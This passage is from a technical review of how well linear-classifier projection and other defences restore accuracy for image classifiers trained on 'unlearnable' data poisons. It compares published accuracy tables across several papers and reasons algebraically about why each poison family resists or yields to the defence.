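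Regions-4 is harder to separate from the photographs. Its signs are constant across each large square, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so much less of the photograph's contribution cancels out. In the extreme case, where a photograph has one flat colour in each square, its typical contribution rises to about 57,000, more than twice the poison's. A linear classifier still sorts every Regions-4 image correctly, so it must find a better weighting than the plain pattern, perhaps one that also uses the sharp steps between squares. The directions it uses probably overlap more with image content than those for random noise do. Removing them should therefore reduce accuracy more, and the accuracy figures are consistent with this.

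OPS leaves a different remainder after projection, because the ten altered pixels hold thirty colour values and the trainer removes only ten directions. If a class's pixel is always white, for instance, removing its brightness still leaves it neutral in hue, while the same pixel in other images usually has a slight tint. Only a nonlinear network could use this weak clue, and the recovered accuracy suggests that ResNet-18 makes little use of it.

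### How much accuracy returns

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each poison with no defence, with adversarial training at a radius of 8/255, and with projection. The table gives accuracy on clean test images.

| Training data | No defence (%) | Adversarial training (%) | Projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.37 | 87.16 | 90.16 |
| LSP | 25.75 | 86.18 | 87.99 |
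| OPS | 15.35 | 11.77 | 87.94 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 14.49 | 85.56 | 89.98 |
| Regions-4 | 10.32 | 85.74 | 86.87 |
| Class-wise random noise | 10.03 | 86.36 | 90.37 |

The last column is most fairly compared with the 90.16% that projection gives on clean images, because that figure already includes the loss of real image content. By this standard, projection removes essentially all the harm from random noise and class-wise error-minimising noise. On the other three, accuracy is two to three points below that figure, with Regions-4 lowest, as the calculation above would suggest. These are single training runs, so the order of the five may be partly due to chance.

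Later tests confirm the main result. In 2026, Wang and colleagues found that, averaged over three runs, projection brought ResNet-18 to 89.73% accuracy on LSP (standard deviation 0.39 points) and 88.98% on OPS (standard deviation 1.02). On a random-noise poison from Tao and colleagues, ResNet-18 reached 89.39%. VGG19 reached 87.63% on LSP and 86.48% on OPS, so accuracy on these two poisons depended much less on the final network than it did with deep hiding. Yu, Wang and colleagues had earlier obtained 86.46% on OPS by combining projection with strong augmentation.

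Of the seven defences that Wang and colleagues tested in their 2026 comparison, projection gave the highest accuracy on both LSP and OPS, with both networks. The second-best defence on OPS was JPEG compression, which reached 80.87% with ResNet-18, about eight points lower than projection.

Projection's advantage over adversarial training is less secure. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated their tests with a vision transformer, adversarial training did better on every poison in the table except OPS, where it reached 10.17% against 72.80% with projection. The differences were small for LSP (75.45% against 74.77% with projection) and class-wise error-minimising noise (76.35% against 76.01%), and larger for random noise (76.23% against 73.05%). Regions-4 was again the hardest for projection, at 67.20% against 75.96% with adversarial training. Projection still took much less computation.

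### Why adversarial training fails on a single pixel

At a radius of 8/255, adversarial training can move each colour value by at most 8 levels. OPS moves a few values much further, for example by painting a mid-grey pixel white, which shifts each of its colour values by about 127 levels. The clean original is therefore far outside the radius, so the guarantee that Tao and colleagues proved does not apply.

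Adversarial training can do worse than ordinary training. It lowered accuracy on OPS from 15.35% to 11.77%, and Wu and colleagues found a similar drop, from 15.56% to 11.08%. This may be because adversarial perturbations can disturb fine detail across the whole photograph, making many genuine features less reliable during training, but can only slightly dim a white dot. The dot then becomes an even more reliable clue by comparison.

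They also tried adversarial training with a limit on the Euclidean length of the whole alteration, which lets the search spend its entire allowance on one pixel. This worked better:

| Radius (Euclidean length) | Accuracy after training on OPS (%) | Accuracy after training on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 43.26 | 87.68 |
| 1 | 50.29 | 82.58 |
| 2 | 73.70 | 73.45 |

Tao and colleagues' argument explains the last row. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, repainting one pixel changes an image by at most √3 (about 1.73). A radius of 2 around the poisoned image therefore always includes the clean original, and at that radius the poison no longer makes any difference. But adversarial training this strong also lowers accuracy on clean images by more than 20 points, so the result is still about 14 points below what projection achieves.

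The choice of norm may also explain why papers report different results for adversarial training on OPS. Wang and colleagues report 40.28% with ResNet-18, far above the 11.77% measured in 2023 but close to what Wu and colleagues obtained with a Euclidean radius of 0.5.

Simple local changes to the images also weaken OPS. Cutout, which blanks out a random square of each training image, raised accuracy to 61.68%, and combining it with RandAugment, a set of random distortions, raised it to 79.70%. A poisoner can respond by painting more pixels. With three per class, accuracy under Cutout alone fell to 25.42%. Projection should be less vulnerable to this, because three fixed pixels still form one pattern per class and a linear classifier can put weight on all of them at once. These experiments did not test that prediction.

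### Why subtracting the class average does not work

Subtracting each class's average image left accuracy at about 13% on LSP and OPS, partly because the trainer can't repeat the subtraction on test images of unknown class. For a strictly fixed pattern, with x̄ₖ the average clean image of class k,

(x + δₖ) − (x̄ₖ + δₖ) = x − x̄ₖ.

Subtracting the class average does not completely remove either of these two poisons. In OPS, the painted pixel has the same colour in every image of its class, so the subtraction sets it to exactly zero in all of them. The pixel still varies in other classes, so its constant value continues to identify the poisoned class. In LSP, the subtraction removes the common pattern but leaves the scatter around it, which differs from class to class.

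A linear classifier can't use either clue, because the subtraction gives every class an average of zero, and by the theorem in *LEACE* no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. A deep network can still learn that a pixel is always zero in one class, or that blocks vary together in a particular way. Both these clues and the mismatch with test images would lower accuracy, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

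### A stronger version of LSP

Projection does much worse when the coloured blocks are stronger. Yu, Wang and colleagues usually limit LSP to a Euclidean length of 1.0, or about 4.6 levels per colour value, but they also tested a length of 4.0, or about 18 levels. Accuracy on the stronger poison was 15.45% without a defence and only 44.48% with projection. At ordinary strengths, the other two groups had measured accuracies of 87.99% and 89.73% with projection.

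Several other defences also performed poorly. Image compression reached 41.41%, and AVATAR, which cleans images with a generative model trained on clean CIFAR-10, reached 41.70%. Adversarial training did better, at 79.10%. The paper's own method had the best result, 86.43%. It uses variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress each image into a short code and rebuild it from that code.

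The paper does not isolate why projection fails here, but the obvious possible explanation is the perturbation's size. Projection is linear, so if the fitted weights stay the same, a perturbation four times as long leaves a remainder four times as long. With weights 14.5 degrees away from the poison, that remainder would be as long as an entire perturbation at the ordinary strength. But a stronger pattern should also be easier for the linear classifier to find, which should bring the weights closer to it. Projection also didn't fail on every enlarged perturbation. The averages in the same test imply that it reached about 77% across three of the other four poisons, whose budgets the researchers had doubled.

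The scatter within each class seems a more likely cause. For a strictly fixed pattern, the algebra at the start of this section holds at any strength. But LSP's blocks vary from image to image along up to 25 directions, or more if the three colours vary separately, and projection removes only ten, so most of the scatter must remain. At ordinary strength it may be too faint to matter, but at four times the strength a deep network could learn to recognise each class by the way its blocks vary. The success of the autoencoder method fits this explanation, because it estimates the noise from both a class code and an image code and so can follow the variation. This is weak support, though, because the method differs from projection in many other ways.

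Clipping could also contribute. Colour values can't go below 0 or above 255, so very dark and very bright pixels may not take the full shift. A shift of 18 levels would reach those limits more often than a shift of 5, so the pattern would depend more on the underlying photograph.

Testing Regions-4 at the same length of 4.0 would help to separate these explanations, because it has no scatter within a class. If projection still recovered about 87%, the scatter in LSP would probably be the cause. A fall similar to LSP's would suggest that size or clipping was the cause instead.

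## Noise computed separately for each image: partial and uneven recovery

A poisoner who computes separate noise for each image doesn't need to use one pattern per class, so the noise on two bird photographs may share a lot or very little. Projection removes only the part of the noise in the ten directions the linear classifier finds. Results therefore vary much more than for fixed patterns. On the poisons below, recovered accuracy ranges from 10% to 88%, and in one case it depends mostly on which network the trainer uses after projection.

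### How poisoners compute the noise

Sample-wise error-minimising noise (EM) is the oldest of these poisons. As Hapuarachchi, Lin and colleagues (2024) summarise the method, the poisoner looks for

min over θ of [ min over δ of L(F(X + δ; θ), Y) ],

with every perturbation kept within the budget. The network's weights θ and the noise δ both work to lower the same training loss. The poisoner trains a network for a few steps on the current noisy images, then freezes it and moves each image's noise in whatever direction lowers the loss further. The two stages alternate until the network's error rate on the noisy images falls below a chosen threshold. All the bird images get their noise from the same network, which probably explains why so much of it is alike. But each photograph has its own gradient, so the noise also varies from one bird to the next.

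The neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA) aims directly at a high loss on clean images. It avoids simulating a training run by replacing the network with a formula. As a network gets wider, its training comes closer to a process that depends only on a fixed kernel K, a function that measures how much training on one image changes the prediction for another. For squared-error loss and learning rate η, the average prediction on validation images V, after training for time t on poisoned images D with labels Y, is

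f̄(V) = K(V, D) K(D, D)⁻¹ (I − e^(−ηK(D, D)t)) Y.

The poisoner can differentiate this expression with respect to the noise and adjust the noise to make the predictions worse. The poisoner doesn't need to train a network or know which architecture the trainer will use.

GUE (game unlearnable example), a method from 2024, treats the two-level problem as a game in which the poisoner first chooses the noise and the trainer then trains on the poisoned images.

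In deep hiding (DH), Meng, Yi and colleagues (2024, *Semantic Deep Hiding for Robust Unlearnable Examples*) conceal a whole picture inside each photograph. They pick one caption per class, with very different meanings across classes, from a large collection of captioned images. An image generator then draws pictures from each caption while following the outlines of the matching photograph, so all the pictures for one class have the same shapes but different textures. A second network blends a picture into each training image, keeping the original's coarse structure and putting most of the change into fine detail, where people are less likely to notice it. An extra term in this network's loss encourages perturbations within a class to have similar representations in a pretrained ResNet-18. The poisoner then clips every change to 8 levels.

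The class-wise version of DH hides the same picture in every image of a class, while the sample-wise version hides a different picture in each image. Even in the class-wise version, the perturbation varies between images because the blending adapts to each photograph.

### How much accuracy returns

In 2023 projection raised a ResNet-18 trained on EM from 24.56% to 65.17%, and one trained on NTGA from 40.78% to 82.21%. Adversarial training did better on both, at 85.64% and 84.85%. The 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues left out NTGA but covered the other three poisons, with three training runs for each figure:

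| Poison | ResNet-18, no defence (%) | ResNet-18, projection (%) | VGG19, no defence (%) | VGG19, projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM | 18.26 ± 0.86 | 64.37 ± 5.09 | 19.61 ± 1.37 | 80.59 ± 1.16 |
| GUE | 11.71 ± 0.66 | 88.33 ± 0.46 | 14.20 ± 1.00 | 85.80 ± 1.41 |
| DH | 10.28 ± 0.49 | 82.67 ± 8.23 | 9.83 ± 0.32 | 17.53 ± 3.27 |

GUE behaves like a class-wise poison. On both networks, projection works about as well against GUE as it does against colour blocks or a single altered pixel, which suggests that most of GUE's shortcut lies in a few directions shared across each class.

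Wang and colleagues don't state whether their EM is sample-wise or class-wise. Their ResNet-18 result suggests sample-wise noise, since it is within a point of the 65.17% from 2023, whereas class-wise EM gave 89.98%. This agreement matters because the 2026 test is the only clear repeat of the 2023 result. The 65.17% figure also appears in the 2024 papers by Yu, Wang and colleagues and by Meng and colleagues. However, the projection results in the paper by Meng and colleagues are almost certainly copied from 2023, since they match to the second decimal place for clean images and for six poisons. Meng and colleagues also used a different EM set, which cut undefended accuracy to 10.10% instead of 24.56%.

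Projection is a poor choice against EM with ResNet-18. Five of the other six defences in the 2026 comparison did better, and the best, converting the images to greyscale, reached 89.09%.

On CIFAR-100, projection raised accuracy on EM only from 8.11% to 28.44%. Accuracy with projection was also low on clean images, at 26.78%, so the projection itself causes most of the shortfall, rather than leftover poison.

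The DH results contradict each other. Meng and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on projected images, and it reached 14.44% on the sample-wise version and 10.00% on the class-wise one, almost the same as with no defence. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the adaptive blending, which gives projection no fixed pattern to remove. The gap between these figures and the 82.67% measured two years later is far too large to be run-to-run variation.

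The later test may have used stronger perturbations, which a linear classifier would find more easily. Adversarial training reached more than 82% on both versions of DH in 2024, but only 49.37% in 2026. It fell to 38.31% on the sample-wise version when Meng and colleagues skipped the final clipping, so that some changes exceeded 8 levels. This is only weak evidence of stronger perturbations, because the two groups' adversarial-training results also disagree on other poisons, including the One-Pixel Shortcut (9.42% against 40.28%). It is still unclear whether projection works against DH, even with ResNet-18.

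### Why EM is only partly repaired

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' explanation, a lack of linear separability, can't account for the weak result on EM, whose poisoned images are 100% linearly separable. It may still account for their results on two other poisons, whose images are only 54% and 62% separable.

So the linear classifier can find a reliable pattern in EM images. The fitted weights are consistent with this, since EM isn't among the three poisons the researchers list as having weights that look like those from clean photographs. This doesn't explain why removing EM's weights leaves so much harm behind.

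The classifier's short training may be part of the explanation. A separability test should fit the classifier as closely as possible, but the defence stops after 20 passes with a rapidly shrinking step size. A classifier that stops early will have learned the pattern common to all the birds, but perhaps not the variations that let a fully fitted one sort every image. The researchers found that training for longer often lowered the final accuracy, so it isn't an easy remedy.

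The other likely cause is the number of shortcut directions in the noise. If the noise on bird images contains several patterns that each identify the class, projection removes only the mixture of them that the classifier relies on, and a deep network can then learn from the rest.

The greyscale result supports this explanation. Greyscale conversion replaces each pixel's three colour values with their weighted average, copied into all three channels. Like projection, it is linear, but it removes 2,048 of the 3,072 dimensions instead of ten. Liu and colleagues found the same strong effect as the 2026 test, with accuracy of 89.15% on EM after greyscale conversion and 88.84% on clean images. Most of EM's harm must therefore lie in differences between colour channels, and a linear operation can remove it if it removes enough of the right directions. Photographs lose little because objects such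 as ships are still recognisable in black and white.

This doesn't show whether the ten removed directions are too few or the wrong ones. A trainer could find out by fitting a second linear classifier to the projected images. If it scored far above the 54% typical of clean CIFAR-10, a linear trace of the poison would remain, and another round of projection might help. If it scored about 54% or less, probably only a nonlinear network could use the remaining shortcut. The 2023 paper doesn't report this test.

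### The odd figure for NTGA

The NTGA result seems puzzling in the opposite way. A logistic regression sorted only 31.48% of the poisoned images correctly, so its weights should have had little to do with the poison. Yet projecting them out of the images doubled the network's accuracy, restoring most of it.

The 31.48% may be a mistake. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues leave NTGA out of the sample pictures in their appendix "due to data ordering of the publicly available poison". They don't say whether the ordering also affected the separability test. If it did, the classifier would have learned from images paired with the wrong labels, and it is possible to estimate how well it would do.

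A linear classifier can memorise a little even when the labels are random. Hapuarachchi and colleagues note that the public NTGA set has 40,000 training images instead of the usual 50,000. Suppose someone fits a classifier by least squares to 40,000 images of 3,072 values each, with ten equally common labels assigned at random. Each image's own label raises its score for that class by about

3,072 / 40,000 = 0.077.

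The labels of all the other images scatter the scores, with a standard deviation of about

√(0.1 × 0.077 × 0.923) = 0.084.

The assigned class therefore has an advantage of about 0.9 standard deviations over the other nine classes and ranks first about 31% of the time. Logistic regression fitted to convergence should give a similar result. With 50,000 images, the estimate would be about 28%.

The match with 31.48% is close enough that mismatched labels are the most likely explanation. The error would have to be confined to that one test, because a network trained on random labels could not have reached 82.21% in the projection experiment. The same paper reports that a linear classifier sorts NTGA's perturbations with 100% accuracy, which would be impossible if the researchers had subtracted the wrong clean photographs. Liu and colleagues also matched the images to their originals. Their reported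 similarity score corresponds to a typical difference of 7.9 levels per colour value, and unrelated photographs differ by far more.

The figure could also be genuine. NTGA's noise might cancel some of the real features that a linear classifier uses, making the poisoned images harder to sort than clean ones, but that wouldn't explain why projection works. Repeating the separability test with correctly matched labels would settle the question. If the true figure were close to 100%, NTGA would no longer be a counterexample to the idea that projection needs separable images, though EM would still show that separability isn't enough for projection to work.

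One reason NTGA recovers better than EM may be that it does less damage in the first place. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues refitted the last layer of poisoned networks on clean images, the best network trained on NTGA reached 57.12% accuracy, against 39.56% for EM and 35.97% for a network with random weights. Networks trained on EM learn little besides the shortcut, but those trained on NTGA evidently learn some real features too, so weakening the shortcut may be enough to make those features dominant.

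After projection, NTGA is 7.95 points below clean images put through the same projection. Some of this gap may come from having 10,000 fewer training images.

### The same images, different networks

Separability is a property of the images alone, so it can't fully predict a result that also depends on the network. After projection, VGG19 does 16 points better than ResNet-18 on EM and 65 points worse on DH, so neither network is generally safer. The vision transformer in the 2023 tests reached 60.15% on EM and 66.19% on NTGA, but its accuracy on projected clean images was only 74.14%. It therefore fell 14 points below its clean accuracy on EM, compared with 25 for ResNet-18, and 7.95 points below on NTGA, the same as ResNet-18.

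These differences probably arise because projection weakens the shortcut without removing it, so networks can learn from either the shortcut or the real features. Every network ignores a very faint shortcut and uses a strong one, but at intermediate strengths, small differences in how a network processes images could determine which it relies on. Results should then also vary more between repeated runs of the same network. With ResNet-18, the standard deviation is 8.23 points on DH and 5.09 on EM, but only 0.46 on GUE.

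Other ways of weakening DH give similarly uneven results. Meng and colleagues smoothed the sample-wise images with a mean filter, which replaces each pixel with the average of its neighbourhood. Accuracy was then 16.06% for ResNet-18, 29.63% for VGG19 and 73.59% for DenseNet-121, a network with many more connections between its layers. With no defence, a vision transformer trained on the sample-wise images reached 65.70%, while the convolutional networks stayed between 10% and 21%. The hidden pictures were apparently harder for the transformer to use as a shortcut.

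The choice of network matters less with more thorough cleaning. In the 2026 tests, JPEG compression gave 81.19% on DH with ResNet-18 and 80.92% with VGG19. ECLIPSE, which cleans images with a generative diffusion model, gave 87.22% and 85.67%, respectively.

A trainer who uses projection on an unknown poison therefore shouldn't rely on one network. Without clean test images, the trainer can't directly detect a failure like VGG19's, but training two different networks and comparing their predictions on new photographs would expose it. A network that is right 83% of the time and one that is right 18% of the time must disagree on most images.

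### Poison made with a linear classifier

In January 2026 Liu and colleagues turned the linear classifier into a tool for the poisoner. Their method, Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), works as follows.

1. The poisoner trains a linear classifier f on the clean images. It has a weight matrix w with one column per class and no constant terms, so f(x) = xw.
2. Each image gets a random starting perturbation δ within 8 levels.
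3. The poisoner freezes the classifier and adjusts each δ in 30 steps to lower a loss with two parts, clipping it to the budget each time.
4. The poisoner subtracts the finished δ from the image and publishes x − δ.

The loss in the third step is

λ · CE(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(f(x − δ), uniform).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. It is small when the classifier can predict the correct label from the perturbation alone, so this term creates the shortcut. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is small when the classifier gives every class the same probability for the published image, so this term hides the real features that a linear classifier could use. The researchers set λ to 0.9, which gives the shortcut term most of the weight.

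The process took 40.53 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 1,650 seconds for EM. Without a defence, a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached 12.77% accuracy, and four other convolutional networks reached between 14.05% and 20.32%. Greyscale conversion, which works well against EM, raised accuracy only to 17.01%. Adversarial training at a radius of 8/255 raised it to 79.25%, just below the 80.59% it gives on clean images.

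Almost all of the effect comes from the shortcut. ResNet-18 reached 13.12% accuracy with ordinary flips and crops when the researchers used only that part of the loss, and 90.71% when they used only the part that hides real features. A deep network can evidently do without most of the information that a linear classifier would use, which is also why projection can discard ten directions of a clean image with only a modest loss of accuracy.

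### What projection would remove from PIL

Liu and colleagues tested PIL against augmentation, JPEG compression and adversarial training, but not against projection, and the 2026 comparison by Wang and colleagues doesn't include PIL. The algebra gives some idea of how well projection would work against it.

Because the classifier is linear, the gradient of the loss with respect to δ is always a weighted sum of the ten columns of w. Imagine a simpler version of PIL that started from zero, followed this gradient exactly and never reached the budget. Every perturbation would then lie in the space spanned by those columns. If Q is a set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space, projection would give

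(I − QQᵀ)(x − δ) = (I − QQᵀ)x.

Projection would remove all of the poison, leaving the trainer with the same result as projecting the clean image. The trainer doesn't have w, but a classifier fitted to the published images would have a good chance of finding the same space, since the whole shortcut would lie inside it.

The real algorithm uses only the sign of the gradient, moving each colour value up or down by the same amount, so the perturbation no longer lies in the ten-dimensional space. If the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve, the angle between the gradient and its pattern of signs is about 37 degrees, and removing the columns of the poisoner's own w would leave about 60% of the perturbation's length. The finished noise does seem to be close to a pattern of signs, because the published similarity score implies a typical change of 7.9 levels out of the permitted 8.

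A trainer can do better than this by fitting the classifier to the published images, because it can then learn the sign patterns. How well this works depends largely on how many different patterns there are. At the first step, random noise gives the classifier almost no information about the class, so the shortcut part of the loss pushes the noise on every bird image in nearly the same direction. Later steps depend on which classes the classifier still confuses for that image, and the other part of the loss depends on the photograph. The result is probably a strong pattern common to each class, with smaller variations around it.

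Projection should remove most of the common pattern and leave most of the variation, so it would probably raise accuracy well above 12.77%. The algebra doesn't determine whether accuracy would be closer to the 65% for EM or the 88% for GUE.

### Do poisons make deep networks more linear?

PIL is named after Liu and colleagues' broader claim that poisons make deep networks behave more like linear ones. If this is true, a linear classifier would be a natural substitute for the deep network, and the projection defence would be better justified.

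Their evidence comes from the fast gradient sign method, an attack that alters a test image in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL).

The one-step attack moves every colour value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss, according to the slope at x. This raises the loss as much as the slope predicts if the loss is linear in that direction, but may raise it less if the loss curves. The researchers therefore treat a larger fall in accuracy as a sign of more linear behaviour.

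With PIL as the poison and ε at 1/255, the accuracy of a network trained on a half-poisoned set fell from 89.73% to 45.33%, while that of a network trained on clean images alone fell from 87.69% to 59.69%. The poison thus added 16.40 percentage points to the drop. EM added 13.37 points and NTGA added 17.50.

This measures vulnerability, and linearity is only one possible cause of it. Accuracy also falls further if the loss is steeper, or if the correct class scored only slightly above the others to begin with. Their measurements of how strongly the network's outputs respond to small changes in the image along different directions suggest that steepness plays a part. The largest response was 72.76 after training on PIL, against 69.03 after training on clean images, while the smallest more than doubled, from 0.334 to 0.799. The network became more sensitive, but it could still be just as curved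 as before.

The effect is also less consistent when a smaller share of the images is poisoned. With 40% of the data carrying NTGA noise, accuracy fell by 37.3 points, against 37.5 for the clean comparison. The networks in these tests hadn't failed, since those trained on half-poisoned data still classified about 89% of clean images correctly. A network trained entirely on poisoned images starts near 10% accuracy, so the attack can barely lower it. A more direct test, which would work even for a network that has failed, would compare the network's actual outputs as the image changes with those predicted from its slope.

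## Adversarial examples and hardened noise: where the linear classifier finds the wrong directions

Projection works poorly against four poisons whose perturbations come from deep networks: targeted adversarial poisoning (TAP), self-ensemble protection (SEP), robust error-minimising noise (REM) and stable error-minimising noise (SEM). The linear classifier still finds ten directions to remove, but on TAP and REM they look like the directions it finds in clean photographs. Removing them discards some real content and leaves most of the shortcut.

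### Noise that borrows another class's features

Fowl and colleagues make TAP with a network F that they train on clean images and then freeze at weights θ*. For each image, the poisoner looks for the perturbation δᵢ within the budget that minimises

L(F(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ*), g(yᵢ)),

where g swaps the labels around so that no class keeps its own. For CIFAR-10, Hapuarachchi and colleagues describe a shift of three places in the list of classes, which pairs birds with dogs and ships with cars. The poisoner takes 250 small steps towards the new class. A bird photograph still looks like a bird to people, but the frozen network now tends to classify it as a dog. The poisoner publishes it with the label "bird".

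A new network trained on these images learns that dog features mean "bird", so it misclassifies real dogs. A ResNet-18 reached 7.25% accuracy on clean test images, which is below chance. Fowl and colleagues also relabelled adversarial examples with the frozen network's predictions, and networks trained on this data did almost as well as networks trained on clean images. The perturbations therefore contain real image features under the wrong labels, whereas colour blocks and random noise are arbitrary patterns.

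Swapping the labels matters more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, accuracy fell from 66.56% to 1.45% with TAP, but only to 36.63% with untargeted noise, which pushes each image away from its own class. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted noise moves images towards a small number of classes, so its features carry little information about the label.

*Self-Ensemble Protection* (SEP, 2022) replaces the single frozen network with several checkpoints, copies of one network saved at different points in its training. The copies' gradients are surprisingly diverse, so the poisoner gets the benefit of an ensemble while training only one network. The method also uses the checkpoints' internal features to guide the noise. It cut accuracy to 17.47% on average, compared with 45.10% for the best earlier results. Wang and colleagues, whose own poison DUNE reuses this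 kind of targeted noise, compared 13 poisons in 2026. SEP did the most damage to an undefended ResNet-18, and TAP did the least.

### Noise hardened against adversarial training

REM and SEM extend ordinary error-minimising noise (EM). Adversarial training defeats EM by pushing the training loss back up. Fu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, found that as the adversarial radius grows, the loss curve for EM images eventually coincides with the curve for clean ones. They therefore put the adversary into the poisoner's own problem:

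min over θ of [ min over δᵘ of ( max over δᵃ of L(F(x + δᵘ + δᵃ; θ), y) ) ].

δᵘ is the noise that the poisoner publishes, with budget ρᵤ, and δᵃ is an imagined adversarial alteration with radius ρₐ. The poisoner looks for noise that keeps the loss low even after the worst such alteration. The inner maximum has no closed-form solution, so the algorithm searches for a damaging δᵃ, holds it fixed, and adjusts δᵘ.

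The budget ρᵤ must be larger than ρₐ. Otherwise the adversary can choose δᵃ = −δᵘ, which restores the clean image, and the worst-case loss can never fall below the clean loss. Fu and colleagues found that ordinary data augmentation easily disabled noise made this way. They fixed this by averaging the loss over random transformations of each poisoned image while computing the noise.

*Stable Unlearnable Example* (2023) introduced stable error-minimizing noise (SEM). The method still trains the poisoner's network on adversarial alterations, but it computes the published noise against random ones, which takes less computation.

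### Why the classifier misses the noise

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that a linear classifier can classify the perturbations of both TAP and REM with 100% accuracy. On the poisoned images, its accuracy fell to 62.40% for TAP and 77.21% for REM, compared with 53.94% on clean images. The defence trains its linear classifier for less time, so it probably learns even less about the noise.

The test on perturbations alone is much easier because there are no photographs to interfere, and the researchers rescale the perturbations to run from 0 to 1, so it doesn't matter how faint they are. In the rough calculation for class-wise random noise, the noise counted about seven times as much as the photograph. If only a tenth of each image's noise followed a pattern common to its class, the photograph would usually outweigh that pattern.

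Pictures of the fitted weights support this account. For TAP and REM, the weights look like the blurred objects that appear when the classifier is fitted to clean data. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that these perturbations are too diverse for a linear model to find features worth projecting out.

If the ten directions were unrelated to the noise, projecting them out would leave √(1 − 10/3,072), or 99.8%, of the noise's length. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the classifier does better on these images than on clean ones. Projection also removes some real content, but this is a smaller problem, because it lowers a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 by only about four points. Nearly all of the failure must therefore come from the remaining noise.

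A more flexible method also isolates this noise poorly. The autoencoder defence of Yu, Wang and colleagues subtracts an estimate of each perturbation. After one round of subtraction alone, accuracy was 93.47% on the colour-block poison LSP, but only 21.12% on TAP, 25.44% on REM and 4.83% on SEP. They point out that adversarial examples can greatly change a network's internal features while barely changing the pixels. Their full method still reached 90.48% on TAP because it also rebuilds every image from a compressed code, which discards much of the noise without identifying it.

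### How much accuracy returns

The 2023 figures below are for ResNet-18. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test SEP or SEM. The 2026 figures are from Wang and colleagues.

| Poison | 2023, no defence (%) | 2023, projection (%) | 2026 ResNet-18, no defence (%) | 2026 ResNet-18, projection (%) | 2026 VGG19, no defence (%) | 2026 VGG19, projection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 7.96 | 14.74 | 31.41 ± 5.41 | 46.35 ± 0.55 | 26.89 ± 1.16 | 52.96 ± 1.27 |
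| SEP | – | – | 9.42 ± 1.72 | 12.58 ± 3.71 | 9.43 ± 1.40 | 10.19 ± 1.10 |
| REM | 26.86 | 25.83 | 25.81 ± 1.36 | 30.18 ± 0.92 | 29.65 ± 2.76 | 32.48 ± 0.53 |
| SEM | – | – | 15.94 ± 2.06 | 15.99 ± 3.05 | 35.89 ± 2.43 | 41.77 ± 3.50 |

On SEP and SEM, the change with ResNet-18 is within the variation between runs. The one-point drop on REM in 2023 is also too small to be meaningful. A vision transformer gained about ten points on TAP (from 31.33% to 41.49%) and nine on REM (from 28.24% to 37.34%). Both results are still far below its 74.14% on projected clean images.

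Hapuarachchi and colleagues report a much better result for projection on SEP, 87.28%. This doesn't contradict the 2026 figure, because they used a budget of only 2/255, and a poison this faint may leave a shortcut that is easy to disrupt.

JPEG compression works far better against these poisons. It discards fine detail whether or not that detail fits a pattern. In the 2026 tests, it brought ResNet-18's accuracy to between 80.99% and 81.58% on all four poisons.

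Stronger noise can make projection more effective, at least for REM. Yu, Wang and colleagues report 33.81% for projection on REM at the usual budget of 8/255. They also tested five poisons at higher strengths, including REM at 16/255. Their average for projection at these strengths implies that REM recovered to at least about 59%, provided that no poison did better than projected clean images. This makes sense if REM at 8/255 is only just too faint for the linear classifier to find. For TAP, the result fell from 53.46% at 8/255 to 22.23% at 16/255, so the classifier apparently can't find TAP's borrowed features even when they are stronger.

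On CIFAR-100, the poison makes little difference to accuracy after projection. Yu, Wang and colleagues measured 29.90% on TAP, 31.06% on REM and 32.03% on SEP, against 33.12% on projected clean images. Projecting out 100 directions may remove more of the noise than projecting out ten, but it also damages the photographs so badly that we can learn little from the comparison. Adversarial training reached 57.91% to 59.34% on the same three poisons.

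### Why papers disagree about TAP

Four papers report recovered accuracies for TAP that range from 14.74% to 75.57%. The papers document these differences between their tests:

| | No defence (%) | Projection (%) | Source of the poisoned images | Augmentation with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval-Segura and colleagues | 7.96 | 14.74 | Published targeted set | None listed |
| Yu, Wang and colleagues | 25.44 | 53.46 | Generated with the code for REM | Strong augmentation and CutMix |
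| Wang and colleagues | 31.41 | 46.35 | Generated with TAP's official implementation | Random flips and crops |
| Hapuarachchi and colleagues | Not measured | 75.57 | Set from Yu, Zhang and colleagues | Not stated |

The accuracies without a defence are the best clue, because they don't involve projection and already differ by more than 20 points. The training schedule can't explain the gap between 7.96% and 25.44%, because both groups trained a ResNet-18 for 60 passes with the same batch size, initial learning rate and type of decay.

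Ordinary augmentation also probably didn't cause that gap. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't list any, but they probably used flips and crops, because their network scored 94.37% on clean images and a ResNet-18 rarely does that well without them. Yu, Wang and colleagues reported almost the same accuracy, 94.57%.

The remaining possible explanation is the poisoned images themselves. The code for REM seems to produce a weaker version of TAP than the published set. Even at 16/255, twice the usual budget, its noise left an undefended network with 18.45% accuracy, while the published set reduced accuracy to 7.96% at 8/255. Neither Yu, Wang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues give the settings they used to generate TAP, such as the number of steps, so we can only guess at the reason for the difference.

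Weaker noise would also explain most of the variation after projection. Projection gained only 7 and 4 points on the two sets that did the most damage without a defence (the published one and the one at 16/255), compared with 15 and 28 points on the two weaker sets.

CutMix probably accounts for part of the 28-point gain. Hapuarachchi and colleagues trained on their set with CutMix as the only defence and reached 30.31%. MixUp, which blends two whole images and their labels, reached 53.28%. But a large gain doesn't require CutMix, because VGG19 gained 26 points in the 2026 tests with only flips and crops.

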